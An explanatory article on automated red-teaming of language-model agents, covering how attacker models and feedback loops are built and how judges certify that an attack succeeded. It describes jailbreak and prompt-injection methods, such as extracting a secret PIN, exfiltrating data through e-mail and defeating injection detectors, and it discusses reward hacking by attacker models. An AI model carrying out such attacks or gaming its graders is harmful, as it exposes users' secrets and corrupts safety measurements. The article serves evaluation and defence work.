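# Feedback loops in automated red-teaming, and who certifies that an attack succeeded

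## The parts of an automated red-teaming run and what counts as success

Automated red-teaming tests an AI system by having another program, usually a language model, attack it. In security work, a red team is a group that plays the adversary so that a system's owner learns of its weaknesses before a real adversary finds them. In the automated version, the program writes an attack, observes how the system responds, and then tries to write a better attack. Developers use the method to find weaknesses before a release, to compare models or safeguards, and to produce attacks for training the system. All of these uses depend on correctly judging whether each attack succeeded, which software does thousands of times, mostly without human review.

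In the running example, which is harmless, a company runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can call tools and act on a user's behalf. The system message, which holds the company's standing instructions to the agent, contains a four-digit PIN and an order never to reveal it. The attacker may only send the agent user messages, and its goal is to make the agent reveal the PIN. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same case to explain that when instructions conflict, the system message outranks the user, so the model should refuse. An automated red-teaming run against this agent has four parts.

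| Part | Receives | Produces | In the PIN test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | the goal, the rules of the test, feedback on earlier attempts | an attack | a user message that tries to draw out the PIN |
| Target | the attack, in a place that a real adversary could reach | a reply, and often tool calls or changes to files and accounts | the agent's answer |
| Judge | the attack and a record of what the target did | a label (success or failure) or a score | a few lines of code that look for the PIN in the answer |
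| Optimiser | the label or score, often the target's reply as well | a revised attack, or a revised attacker | a decision to drop the direct request and try another approach |

In practice the parts overlap. Guo and colleagues use an attacker that also acts as the optimiser. It proposes a message and calls a tool that inserts it into the target's conversation. The tool returns pass or fail from a Python check, sometimes with the target's reply. The attacker then revises until it reaches its query budget, the number of attempts it may make. In other systems, the scores update the attacker's weights or steer a search procedure. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) splits the optimiser into a critic, which works out what stopped the last attack, and a proposer, which writes the next one.

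The PIN makes a good test because code can check for the digits, so nobody has to decide whether an answer is offensive or dangerous. Guo and colleagues included only tasks that a short program can grade, and left out jailbreaks for that reason. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a similarly clear test for other goals, in which the tester plants a marker phrase in the hidden instruction and the judge only checks whether the marker appears in the output.

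A jailbreak is an attack in which the user tries to get a model to do something that its designer wants it to refuse. A prompt injection is an attack in which text with no authority to give orders, such as a web page that an agent reads, makes the agent act against the people it should obey. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by who is working against whom. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to include a user's attempt to override the system message. Under that definition, the PIN test is a "direct" prompt injection, and the same attack in an e-mail that the agent opens is an indirect one.

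### From hand-written tests to trained attackers

People used to write red-teaming tests by hand, which was expensive and limited the number and variety of failures they found. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write the tests instead. It generated half a million questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier that the researchers had trained to recognise offensive text labelled the answers. The classifier flagged 18,444 answers, or 3.7%, as offensive. The human-written set they used for comparison contained 2,598 opening questions.

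They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's output as the reward. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Most of the offensive replies therefore came from one weakness that the attacker found repeatedly. A success rate doesn't measure this repetition, which is one reason to read the attacks as well as count them.

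Human testers were still needed after red-teaming was automated. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues described existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and routinely weaker than those of expert humans. The more than 500 participants in their online contest found successful attacks in every scenario.

By 2026, an attacker could be a model trained at very large scale. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained one against a population of targets that improved alongside it, using about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. It found more working attacks than human contestants had in the same scenarios. The targets have also changed, from chatbots that might say something offensive to agents that read mail, edit files and run code, so a successful attack now often results in an action by the agent.

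### The attack success rate

The usual summary of a run is the attack success rate, or ASR. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write it in a form that keeps the judge in view:

ASR(E) = (1/N) Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the i-th attack, M(xᵢ) is the response of the target M, and N is the number of attempts. E is the evaluator, or judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The rate depends on both M and E, so a change in the evaluator can change the rate even if the target stays the same.

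Suppose a run makes 100 attempts to extract the PIN. The agent refuses with a stock phrase in 60 replies, changes the subject or gives a wrong number in 30, reveals only the first two digits in 8, and reveals all four in 2. A judge that counts every reply without a stock refusal as a success reports an ASR of 40%. A judge that looks for the first two digits reports 10%, and one that looks for all four reports 2%. The 40% figure is wrong because 30 of the 40 replies it counted revealed none of the PIN. Whether 10% or 2% is correct depends on whether the company forbade revealing any part of the PIN or only the whole PIN. Guo and colleagues use separate tasks for whole and partial PINs.

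Published results show wider gaps than this. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates a harmful request into a language that models have seen little text in, such as Zulu or Guarani. Over 50 requests and three target models, a keyword rule that looks for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that scored the answers for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness gave 2.7%. The researchers then read the 50 selected responses from one of the targets and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't answer the request. This discredits the 96.0% figure, but the 2.7% figure isn't established either, because earlier accuracy checks on the scoring scheme had used a different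 model as judge.

The problem affects many kinds of attack. Erez and colleagues examined Garak, a widely used open-source scanner that sends a set of attacks to a model and tallies the results. In 22 of 25 attack categories, the scanner's default judges and a language-model judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses.

The formula also doesn't specify what N counts. Above, N counts attempts, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most published rates count attack goals, and that a goal often counts as met if any one of many attempts succeeds. Suppose ten agents each guard a different PIN and the attacker sends each one 20 messages. If 6 of the 200 messages work, spread across 3 agents, the ASR is 3% per attempt and 30% per goal with a budget of 20 attempts.

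The rate per goal climbs with the budget even if the attacks get no better. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one success. This calculation assumes independent attempts, so it is only a guide for a working feedback loop, where the attacker learns from its failures.

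Chouldechova and colleagues found that this effect undermines a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. The reported success rates were 0.89 and 0.31, but the first was based on the best of 392 responses per request and the second on a single response. Repeated attempts may account for much of the success attributed to clever attacks. When the researchers sent harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a setting that makes its answers highly variable, the rate per goal was 0.83. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 0.88, under a somewhat different judge.

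Which rate to use depends on the adversary the tester has in mind. If the company's agent closes the conversation after three suspicious messages, the company needs the ASR per goal within three attempts, but it needs the ASR within many more attempts if an adversary can open new conversations all night. Wallace and colleagues use both kinds of rate and state which one each figure is, so readers can interpret the figures. They report the share of test cases with at least one success when they study the effect of more queries, and the average over attempts when they compare successive models.

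### When a success is real

A label of 1 means only that the judge's test came out positive. It indicates a weakness worth acting on if the attack reached its goal, stayed within the threat model, and produced a result that would matter outside the test.

If an agent answers "the PIN is 4821" when the PIN is 7306, it has leaked nothing, and an attack meant to extract the PIN has failed. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how well commercial and open-source red-teaming services attack real agent applications, therefore disregards what an agent claims to have done and looks for evidence that protected information reached someone who should not have it. In one scenario, a seller tries to make a shopping agent e-mail him a customer's details, and the judge searches the outgoing mail for those details. Checking the state of the system can also produce a false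 success. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) gives the example of an attack that aims to delete a file that was missing from the start. The judge finds no file and reports a success, although the agent ignored the attack. Checking that the file exists before the run prevents this error.

The threat model specifies what the simulated adversary knows, controls and wants. In the PIN test, the adversary controls only the user messages. If the attacker exploits a bug in the test software to delete the secrecy instruction from the system message, the agent may give out the PIN and the code will find the digits, but the result is worthless because no customer can edit the system message. A valid attack achieves its goal using only the access that the rules allow. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files. They use code and language-model checks to reject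 attempts that go beyond this, and give those attempts a reward of zero.

A threat model can also give the attacker more access than real adversaries would have, in which case a valid attack supports a narrower claim. Nasr and colleagues distinguish adversaries who know a model's internals, those who see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and those who see only the text it produces. The attacker in Wallace and colleagues' work often saw these probabilities and sometimes saw the target's whole working record. The resulting success rate is therefore not a forecast for a company whose adversaries will see only the agent's replies.

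Judging whether a result matters outside the test is the hardest of these points to automate. If the system message includes the PIN with a note that it isn't secret, an attacker that gets the agent to reveal it has reached its goal within the rules, but nobody has lost anything. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published set of 160 prompts, all supposedly requesting something that the providers' policies prohibit, so a high success rate on those prompts is weak evidence of danger. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and violate nothing in two.

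The test setting can also be unrealistic. Wallace and colleagues concede that one of their evaluations overstates what real attackers would achieve, because the target ran without the system-level protections it has in production. Their most persuasive result on this point comes from a live system, the agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, their attacker got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

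### The score in the loop and the final verdict

During the search, the judge sends the attacker an in-loop score that shapes its next attempt. At the end, a final verdict decides what the tester reports as a success. One piece of software can produce both the score and the verdict, but they are distinct, and Chouldechova and colleagues give them separate symbols in their formal account of jailbreaking. In self-certification, the attacker, or the score that guided its search, also gives the final verdict.

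In the first well-known experiment in the field, by Perez and colleagues, the classifier that rewarded the attacker also produced the figure of more than 40%. They were aware of the risk and advised that a classifier that raises many false alarms should only pick out candidates for other classifiers or people to confirm.

The danger in self-certification is reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Even the PIN test allows it, because an attacker that got the agent to list every number from 0000 to 9999 would satisfy the code that looks for the PIN without learning anything about it. An optimiser can't distinguish this from a leak, since both score 1, and it will favour whichever is easier to produce. A final verdict from a different source can catch the difference. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this kind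 of exploitation. When Wallace and colleagues reran a set of human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, human inspection showed that the one apparent success was a grading error.

### Whom a wrong verdict misleads

If the list of 10,000 numbers is reported as a leak, the developer may train the agent to refuse harmless requests for lists of numbers, and will look in the wrong place for the real weakness. A buyer comparing two agents may reject one because it produces such lists more readily. Erez and colleagues note that success rates influence both model comparisons and decisions to deploy. Researchers depend on these labels too. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, observes that attack papers, defence papers and public rankings all rely on automated judges that define success differently, so apparent progress from one paper to the next can come from a change of judge.

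A missed success misleads whoever approves the release and the customers whose secrets the agent holds. The judge may have overlooked a leak, for instance because the agent spelled the PIN out in words, or the attacker may have been too weak to find the leak. Zhou and colleagues stress that a report of no violations doesn't show whether the agent resisted or the red-teaming service failed to test it properly, and that an attack that timed out or never reached the agent is not evidence of resistance.

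Perez and colleagues considered missed failures worse than false alarms. A reviewer can catch a false alarm by trying to reproduce it, but a missed leak stays among thousands of attempts marked unsuccessful, which nobody has a reason to reopen. They therefore lowered the threshold at which the classifier flags a reply and accepted more false positives. This trade is sensible if a team has people to check the flagged replies, but poor if it publishes the count unchecked.

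## How results steer the next attack

A refusal from the PIN agent helps an attacker only if it changes the attacker's next message. Nasr and colleagues describe the process as a four-step loop: propose, score, select and update. The attacker proposes one or more attacks, and the test software runs them against the target and scores the results. The attacker then selects the attempts worth building on and updates whatever produces the next batch.

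Human testers follow the same steps. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, participants submitted an attack, watched the target's reasoning and tool calls, and received a pass or fail. They then shortened their best attempts, because longer attacks earned fewer points.

Attacks that adapt succeed far more often than fixed ones. One of the targets in the same study was a Llama model that its developers had fine-tuned to resist prompt injections. A single fixed attack text succeeded in 5% of the scenarios, while a search attack succeeded in 96%, with a median of 37 queries to the first success. But the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, so the gap reflects the benefit of both feedback and many attempts.

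### What each method learns from and what it changes

In the simplest loop, a language model reads the goal, its earlier attempts, the target's replies and the judge's comments or scores, then writes a new version of the attack. Only its input changes, so the model starts from scratch on the next goal unless the designer stores the lessons somewhere. *Align to Misalign* (Koo, Kim and Kim, 2025) uses two well-known methods of this kind, PAIR and TAP, for comparison. In PAIR, a judge model's feedback guides each rewrite. TAP organizes the rewrites as a tree, expanding and evaluating several versions in parallel.

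Evolutionary search keeps a population of attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a controller picks some of the best past attempts and some random ones, and passes them with their scores to a language model, which writes eight new candidates. The controller sorts the results into a grid by length and diversity and keeps only the best attack in each cell, so a short attack doesn't have to beat a long one to survive. The stored population changes from round to round, and with it the examples that the language model sees. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The researchers tried two evolutionary algorithms and doubt that the choice between them matters much. They found the scoring harder to get right.

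A contextual bandit is a small learning system that repeatedly chooses among many options and uses the reward from each choice to update its estimates of which options will earn a reward. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), from researchers at the bank Capital One, applies this method to a public collection of about 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 jailbreak tactics. Combining one query with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possible instructions for the attacker model, according to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*. An earlier framework, WildTeaming, draws these combinations at random. The bandit instead predicts which combination is likely to succeed and revises its predictions after each verdict from the judge.

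The bandit has only about 2,200 parameters in its simplest configuration, but it can handle trillions of options because it receives each query and tactic as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A success with one combination therefore raises the predicted value of similar combinations that the bandit has never tried. A single setting controls the balance between exploring new areas and concentrating on those that have already worked.

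In runs of 10,000 trials, the bandit more than doubled WildTeaming's attack success rate against three open-weight models. Both methods use the same ingredients, so this is good evidence that feedback helps. The results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, are harder to interpret. The system found a working attack for nearly every behaviour, but it had up to 150 attempts at each one, after 10,000 training trials that were not counted. If attempts were independent, a 2% chance of success per attempt would break about 95% of behaviours in 150 attempts. The figures for rival methods came from earlier publications. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the attacks within the loop, and Help Net Security reports that the researchers checked a subset of the results with a second classifier.

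In reinforcement learning, the score changes the attacker's weights, so what the attacker learns from one goal can carry over to others. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five rounds for each task. In each round, the attacker sent an attack, then read the target's output and the score before trying again. The GRPO algorithm then compared the sessions and made the choices behind the higher-scoring ones more likely. The attacker also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.

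Gradient-based methods edit an attack piece by piece, using the target's internal calculations to estimate which change would help most. They usually need full access to the model, and Nasr and colleagues think these methods are still unreliable against language models.

### What the attacker gets to see

Two attackers that use the same method can perform very differently if one of them receives richer feedback.

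| Feedback | In the PIN test | Advantage | Limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | whether the PIN appears in the answer | measures the goal directly when code can check it | gives a near miss and a hopeless attempt the same score |
| Graded score | a judge model's rating, from 1 to 10, of how close the agent came to revealing the PIN | ranks the failures | depends on the judge's idea of "close" |
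| Token likelihoods | the probability that the agent assigns to a reply containing the PIN | can show progress while the agent still refuses | requires access that many real adversaries lack, and a known wording for success |
| Full trajectory | the agent's reasoning, tool calls and answer | can show why the attack failed | the attacker has to interpret it, and real adversaries rarely see all of it |

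A yes-or-no score is the easiest kind of feedback to trust but often the hardest to learn from. GRPO, for example, learns from differences in score between sessions on the same task. If each session has a 1% chance of success, all the sessions fail in about 72% of groups of 32 (0.99³² ≈ 0.72), and the attacker learns nothing from those groups because every score is the same. If the chance is 0.1%, this happens in 97% of groups. The problem is worst against robust targets, which are often the ones testers most want to examine.

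Search methods have the same difficulty. Nasr and colleagues explain that a yes-or-no score would have made their evolutionary search nearly random, because it would not distinguish promising failures from useless ones. They also found token likelihoods unhelpful for this search. Instead, they showed the attacker the target's outputs and a score from 1 to 10 that a separate critic model derived from them. Their reinforcement-learning attacks did use likelihoods, probably because the goals were different. Some of the reinforcement-learning tasks required the target to produce a fixed phrase, whose probability is easy to measure, while the search attack had to make an agent carry out a series of actions.

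Training the attacker on an easier target can make feedback less sparse, but *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers trained on weak models tend to overfit to them and transfer poorly to stronger ones. Designers therefore often keep the difficult target and add a graded judge. The choice of grading scale matters a great deal. When Koo and colleagues changed only the judge's scoring instructions, the same attack loop produced markedly different success rates.

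However, a graded score measures something other than success. Koo and colleagues observe that an attack can score high and still fail. In the PIN test, a critic might give 3 to a flat refusal and 7 to an apologetic reply that discusses the PIN at length without revealing it. An attacker guided by the critic's scores could raise its average from 3 to 7 without extracting any digits. That does little harm as long as the final verdict still depends on whether the digits were revealed.

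Richer feedback also changes the threat model. When Nasr and colleagues attacked systems protected by a separate prompt-injection detector, they gave the attacker the detector's confidence score as well as its decision. An adversary facing a commercial product would rarely see that score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the attack had a success rate of at least 90% against three detectors and 71% against a fourth.

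### The training loop of GPT-Red

GPT-Red, the attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained alongside its targets, combines several of these kinds of feedback. Its training loop, called self-play, has eight steps.

1. The software draws an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one target model. The target might have the task of summarising a user's e-mail.
2. It chooses an insertion point and a goal for the attacker. The insertion point could be the body of one e-mail, and the goal could be to make the target send private data to an outside address. The attacker also receives some limited information, typically the user's latest message.
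3. The attacker practises. It writes a candidate attack to a file and calls a tool that places the text at the insertion point and runs the target. The tool can return the target's trajectory, its token likelihoods and comments from judge models.
4. When the attacker is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one attack. The software discards all the practice runs.
5. The software checks that the submitted attack is valid, and may also enforce a format or a length. An invalid attack earns nothing.
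6. The software inserts the valid attack into the original task and resumes the target from that point.
7. It calculates the rewards. The attacker earns its reward if the attack achieves the goal, and the target earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. The two rewards needn't mirror each other, because a target can ignore the attack and still do its task badly.
8. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the target.

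Discarding the practice runs matters because language models can respond differently to the same message from one run to the next. Suppose a message gets the PIN out of the agent in 5% of runs, and the attacker tries it 20 times in practice. The chance of at least one practice success is 64%, but the chance of earning the reward after submission is still only 5%. Over many rounds, the attacker gains more from finding messages that work reliably than from finding ones that happened to succeed in practice. By contrast, the reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues scores a session by the best of its five rounds, so a lucky round counts in full.

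However, a fresh run can't correct a faulty judge. If the check behind the reward accepts a wrong answer, an attack that benefits from the mistake during practice will probably benefit again after submission. Wallace and colleagues saw attackers exploit ambiguous grading rules.

Another experiment tested whether learning from earlier queries works better than making more of them. The attacker was a prompted language model with no further training, rather than GPT-Red, and the target was a GPT-5-series model on the instruction-conflict tasks of *IH-Challenge*. The attacker made either N independent attempts or N queries in sequence, where it could read the earlier results before writing the next attack. For the same number of queries, the sequential attacker had the higher success rate, and its lead tended to grow as N increased.

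Both conditions in this comparison allow the same number of queries, unlike those in the comparison between the fixed attack text and the 800-query search. It covers only one untrained attacker on tasks that a program can grade, so the advantage may be larger or smaller when the feedback comes from a less reliable judge. It also counts a success anywhere in the sequence, a more lenient rule than the one used in GPT-Red's training.

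In one GPT-Red run, the attacker identified a four-digit PIN through a series of practice queries, each of which narrowed the range of possible values. If every answer cuts the remaining candidates to a tenth, four answers are enough to find one PIN among 10,000. Independent attempts can't narrow the range this way, because each query depends on the previous answer. Under the training rules, the attacker gets no reward for just learning the PIN, since the reward depends on what the target does after the submission.

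Training makes a model better at using the practice tool. On held-out prompt-injection scenarios, GPT-Red had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 after the same number of practice calls, and it tended to make more calls. In a separate exercise, both models attempted ten data-theft tasks and could carry lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. This agrees with the first result, but the test was modest, with only three runs per model.

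Self-play makes the attacker's success rate during training hard to interpret. In smaller experiments with the same algorithm, the rate dipped when the target learned to resist the current approach and rose again when the attacker found another, so a dip doesn't mean the attacker has become weaker. To measure the attacker's progress, Wallace and colleagues saved versions of both models throughout one run and tested them against each other. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the target. Attackers trained against a fixed target did well against that target but worse against others, and their attacks were more likely to lose variety.

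### Evolving the whole attacking system

In GPT-Red, people designed the loop and the attacker learned within it. Yuan and colleagues' AgenticRed applies the four steps to the design of the loop itself. It proposes complete red-teaming programs, scores each by its attack success rate, selects the best and adds it to an archive that informs the next proposals.

A language model called the meta agent, here GPT-5, reads the archive and writes three new programs in each of ten generations. Each program attacks 16 goals from HarmBench, and if one crashes, GPT-5 receives the error message and tries to fix the program. The program with the highest success rate then attacks 50 goals and enters the archive with its result. With 16 goals, a single success changes the rate by more than six percentage points, so luck has some influence on which program survives. The larger test gives a better estimate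 for the survivor but can't bring back a stronger program that lost the first round.

Against Llama 2 7B, the best evolved program succeeded on 96% of the goals, 46 percentage points more than the better of the two programs in the starting archive. When Yuan and colleagues generated one program per generation instead of three, the best result was six points lower. If that result also came from 50 goals, the three-goal difference could easily be chance.

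Their first attempt had failed almost completely. Its programs could not query the target or the judge, and none of the three evolved designs they report exceeded 2%. Yuan and colleagues plausibly blame the missing feedback, but GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than GPT-5, designed those programs. The later experiments show that the designer matters too. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5, the programs improved only slightly on the archive. The starting examples also made a difference. Without the stronger of the two initial programs, progress stopped after the second generation, even though the new programs could still query the target and the judge.

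In AgenticRed, a program can query the HarmBench classifier during an attack, read its confidence, and stop as soon as the classifier judges the attack successful. The same classifier then provides the success rate used to select programs, as well as the main reported result. AgenticRed therefore relies on self-certification for both individual attacks and whole programs, and a mistake that the classifier makes consistently could become part of a program's design.

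Yuan and colleagues recognised this risk and rescored the results with StrongREJECT, a judge that rates the quality of a harmful answer from 0 to 1. The evolved programs averaged 0.58 against Llama 2 7B and 0.59 against Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.12 and 0.23 for AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier automated attack. The improvement holds under a judge that played no part in the selection. But the classifier had accepted at least 96% of the evolved programs' responses, and their average StrongREJECT score was little more than half the maximum, so many of them were probably incomplete or vague.

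Five people also labelled 200 responses, and the researchers treated the majority vote as correct. The classifier had marked 151 of these responses as successes, but 13 of them were failures, giving a precision of 0.91. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the attacks are not products of reward hacking, and the figures support this for most of the attacks. However, the classifier accepted a quarter of the responses that people considered failures, and a longer search could exploit these errors.

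The evolved programs also worked on models that were not used to develop them, although they sometimes needed many queries. A program evolved against Llama 2 7B succeeded on every HarmBench goal against GPT-5.1, with an average of 94 queries per success. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, it succeeded on 48% of goals and needed 736 queries per success.

### Tuning the judge along with the attacks

AMIS, a method that Koo and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, changes the judge model's scoring template during the run. The template contains the instructions for rating a response from 1 to 10. The researchers wanted the detail of a graded score without depending on a scale fixed in advance.

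AMIS has an inner loop that improves the attacks on each harmful request and an outer loop that improves the template used to score them. With the template unchanged, the inner loop repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring attacks, asks the attacker model for new ones based on them, and scores those. After the inner loop has worked through all the requests, the outer loop calculates how well the template's scores agreed with a yes-or-no label for each attempt. Another language model receives the templates tried so far, each with its agreement score, and writes a new one intended to agree better with the labels. The inner loop then starts again, taking half of its starting material from the best earlier attacks.

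For a single attempt, the agreement score is

α = 100 × (1 − |s − s*| / 9)

Here s is the template's score for an attempt, and 9 is the width of the scale from 1 to 10. The ideal score s* is 10 if the yes-or-no label is a success and 1 if it is a failure. A failed attempt scored 1 therefore has an agreement of 100, and one scored 5.5 has an agreement of 50. A successful attempt scored 8 has an agreement of about 78. The template's overall score is the average agreement over all attempts.

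This formula conflicts with the reason for using a graded score. A template reaches a perfect 100 only if it gives every failure a 1 and every success a 10, which would reproduce the sparse yes-or-no signal that AMIS was meant to improve on. A template that gives a near miss a 5 loses points, although near misses are what the attacker most needs to recognise. The average can also mislead when successes are rare. If 95% of attempts fail, a template that gives every attempt a 1 scores 95 without recognising any success. AMIS seems to avoid these extremes, since Koo and colleagues report that updating the template consistently improved the search. But the benefit can't come from agreement alone, and a designer who maximised agreement might lose it.

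A more serious concern is that the judge model also produces the yes-or-no label, which Koo and colleagues call the ground truth. It uses a different prompt that asks only whether the attack succeeded. AMIS therefore aligns a model's ratings from 1 to 10 with the same model's yes-or-no verdicts. Nothing in the loop checks either the ratings or the verdicts against a human judgement or an observable event such as a leaked PIN.

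Suppose the yes-or-no judge in the PIN test treats any four-digit number in the agent's answer as a leak, and the agent sometimes invents a number to satisfy a persistent user. The outer loop would favour templates that score these invented numbers 10, and the inner loop would then search for messages that produce more of them. The agreement score and the attack success rate would both rise even though the PIN stayed secret. A fixed template might have given the invented numbers a low score, exposing the disagreement, but AMIS treats disagreement with the yes-or-no judge as a fault in the template and tries to remove it.

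*Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) suggests how often such a reference might be wrong. Five people rated 100 answers from Llama 2 7B, and the researchers compared the median ratings with GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts. They report 92% accuracy, a 12% false positive rate and a 14% false negative rate, and call the judge reasonably reliable. These figures can't all be correct under the usual definitions, because an overall error rate between 12% and 14% would mean an accuracy of 86% to 88%.

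Even with error rates of that size, a judge could badly mislead AMIS when successes are rare. If 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeeded, a judge with those two error rates would label about 43 of them correctly and mark about 114 failures as successes. Almost three quarters of the attempts that should score 10 under the template would then be failures.

Koo and colleagues report success rates of 88% against Claude 3.5 Haiku and 100% against Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o mini provided the labels, and a request counted as broken if at least one attack on it produced a harmful answer. They acknowledge that their method relies on the yes-or-no prompt, so they also report other evaluations, including StrongREJECT scores. A second automated judge is a useful check, but it may accept some of the same bad answers as the first. In the PIN test, a few lines of code could provide the yes-or-no labels, so real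 leaks would shape the template. For harmful requests, people would have to label at least a sample of the attempts before anyone could treat the model's verdicts as a reference.

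## Who should decide that an attack succeeded

When the PIN agent answers with four digits, the attacker may declare success, a program may compare the digits with the real PIN, or a person may read the conversation. The table lists the main sources of a final verdict, roughly from least to most independent of the attacker.

| Who decides | Cost and speed | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker itself | free and immediate | takes an invented number for the PIN |
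| The attacker's model in a new role | one extra model call, a few seconds | misreads the same replies that misled the attacker |
| The in-loop judge, used again | free, because the score already exists | confirms the mistakes that the attacker learned to exploit |
| A separate model | one or more calls per candidate | applies another definition of success, or has the same blind spots as the in-loop judge |
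| A programmatic check | almost free to run, but someone has to write it | accepts anything that satisfies the rule, and misses a PIN spelled out in words |
| A human | minutes per conversation | skims long replies, and may disagree with the next reader |

The ranking of judges can depend on how each was used. Code that rewarded the attacker throughout the search may be a worse final judge than a model the attacker never optimized against.

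### How testers assign the verdict

The attacker's own claim of success works well as a signal to stop searching. Wallace and colleagues use it only for that when training GPT-Red, and they base the reward on a fresh run.

In a case study, the security firm Dreadnode used one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi, to both write attacks and judge them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes the firm's agent, which takes a goal in plain English, picks attacks and scoring methods from a library, runs them and reports the results. In the case study, the agent ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85%. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dreadnode chose Kimi for both jobs because models with stricter safety training often refuse such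 work.

The 85% is 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. But the same results table classes only 401 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks and 20 as partial successes. It lists the other 253 as refusals, so at least 152 findings must be refusals. The table also lists exactly 152 low-severity findings, so the headline rate probably counts refusals that scored low instead of zero. A more independent judge wouldn't have prevented this, because the problem is what the rate counts. Dheekonda and colleagues do warn that automated judges can overestimate severity, and their software lets an operator reclassify any finding and then recalculates the totals.

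*ATTCK-R* (2026), a method for jailbreaks that unfold over long conversations, reuses the in-loop judge. The same judge guides the attacker and decides at the end whether it succeeded. To check the judge, the researchers had two doctoral students in cybersecurity label 279 conversations. They then compared three judge models by F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real violations that the judge finds. The best model scored 86% and the others 66% and 62%. The researchers estimate that their judge accepts about 12% of failures and misses about 15% of successes. With those rates,

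reported ASR = 0.12 + 0.73 × true ASR

The reported error of about 2.5 percentage points in the success rate can be right only if the true rate is between roughly 35% and 54%. If every attack failed, the judge would still count 12% of them as successes.

Strands Evals, a toolkit for testing AI agents, separates the decision to stop an attack from the decision that it succeeded. Each attack strategy has its own threshold for stopping early, which an older version of the Strands Agents documentation describes as a lightweight check inside the attack loop. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* explains that another evaluator then reads the whole conversation, including any tool calls, and gives the authoritative score. A refusal scores 0, partial success 0.3, substantial success 0.7 and full compromise 1. By default, any score of 0.3 or more counts as a breach, so an agent that leaked two digits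 of a PIN would probably fail the test. A user who wants to count only substantial leaks has to raise the breach threshold to 0.7. The user can also choose the judge model, so the two decisions aren't guaranteed to come from different models.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how a separate verdict changes the results. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, using a fast scorer to steer the searches. A panel of five models from five companies then reviewed every attempt the scorer flagged as a success. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judged the response harmful. The panel rejected more than a quarter of the flagged attempts in all but one of the reported combinations of attack and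 target, and as many as 84.5% in one.

People are too slow to judge every attempt, so researchers usually have them check a sample. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a safety classifier labelled the responses, and three people independently reviewed a subset and settled disagreements by majority vote. Human reviewers need to read whole responses. When Franco read a sample of jailbreaks that a panel had unanimously confirmed, about a fifth opened with a refusal or an educational disclaimer, but most of those went on to supply what the attacker wanted. Someone who read only the first lines would have wrongly overruled the panel on those responses.

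### The argument against self-certification

The case against self-certification has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The loop keeps and builds on the attacks with the highest scores.
2. Some attacks score high although they failed.
3. Selection for high scores favours those attacks.
4. The score therefore overstates how many of the selected attacks succeeded.

Any working feedback loop selects for high scores, but some select more strongly than others. In Franco's study, one family of attacks used a persuasion technique to rewrite a request once and never received the target's reply. The PAIR attack could refine its message up to 12 times in each of eight parallel streams, and stopped when the scorer reported a success. PAIR therefore had many more chances to get a reply that the scorer wrongly counted as a success.

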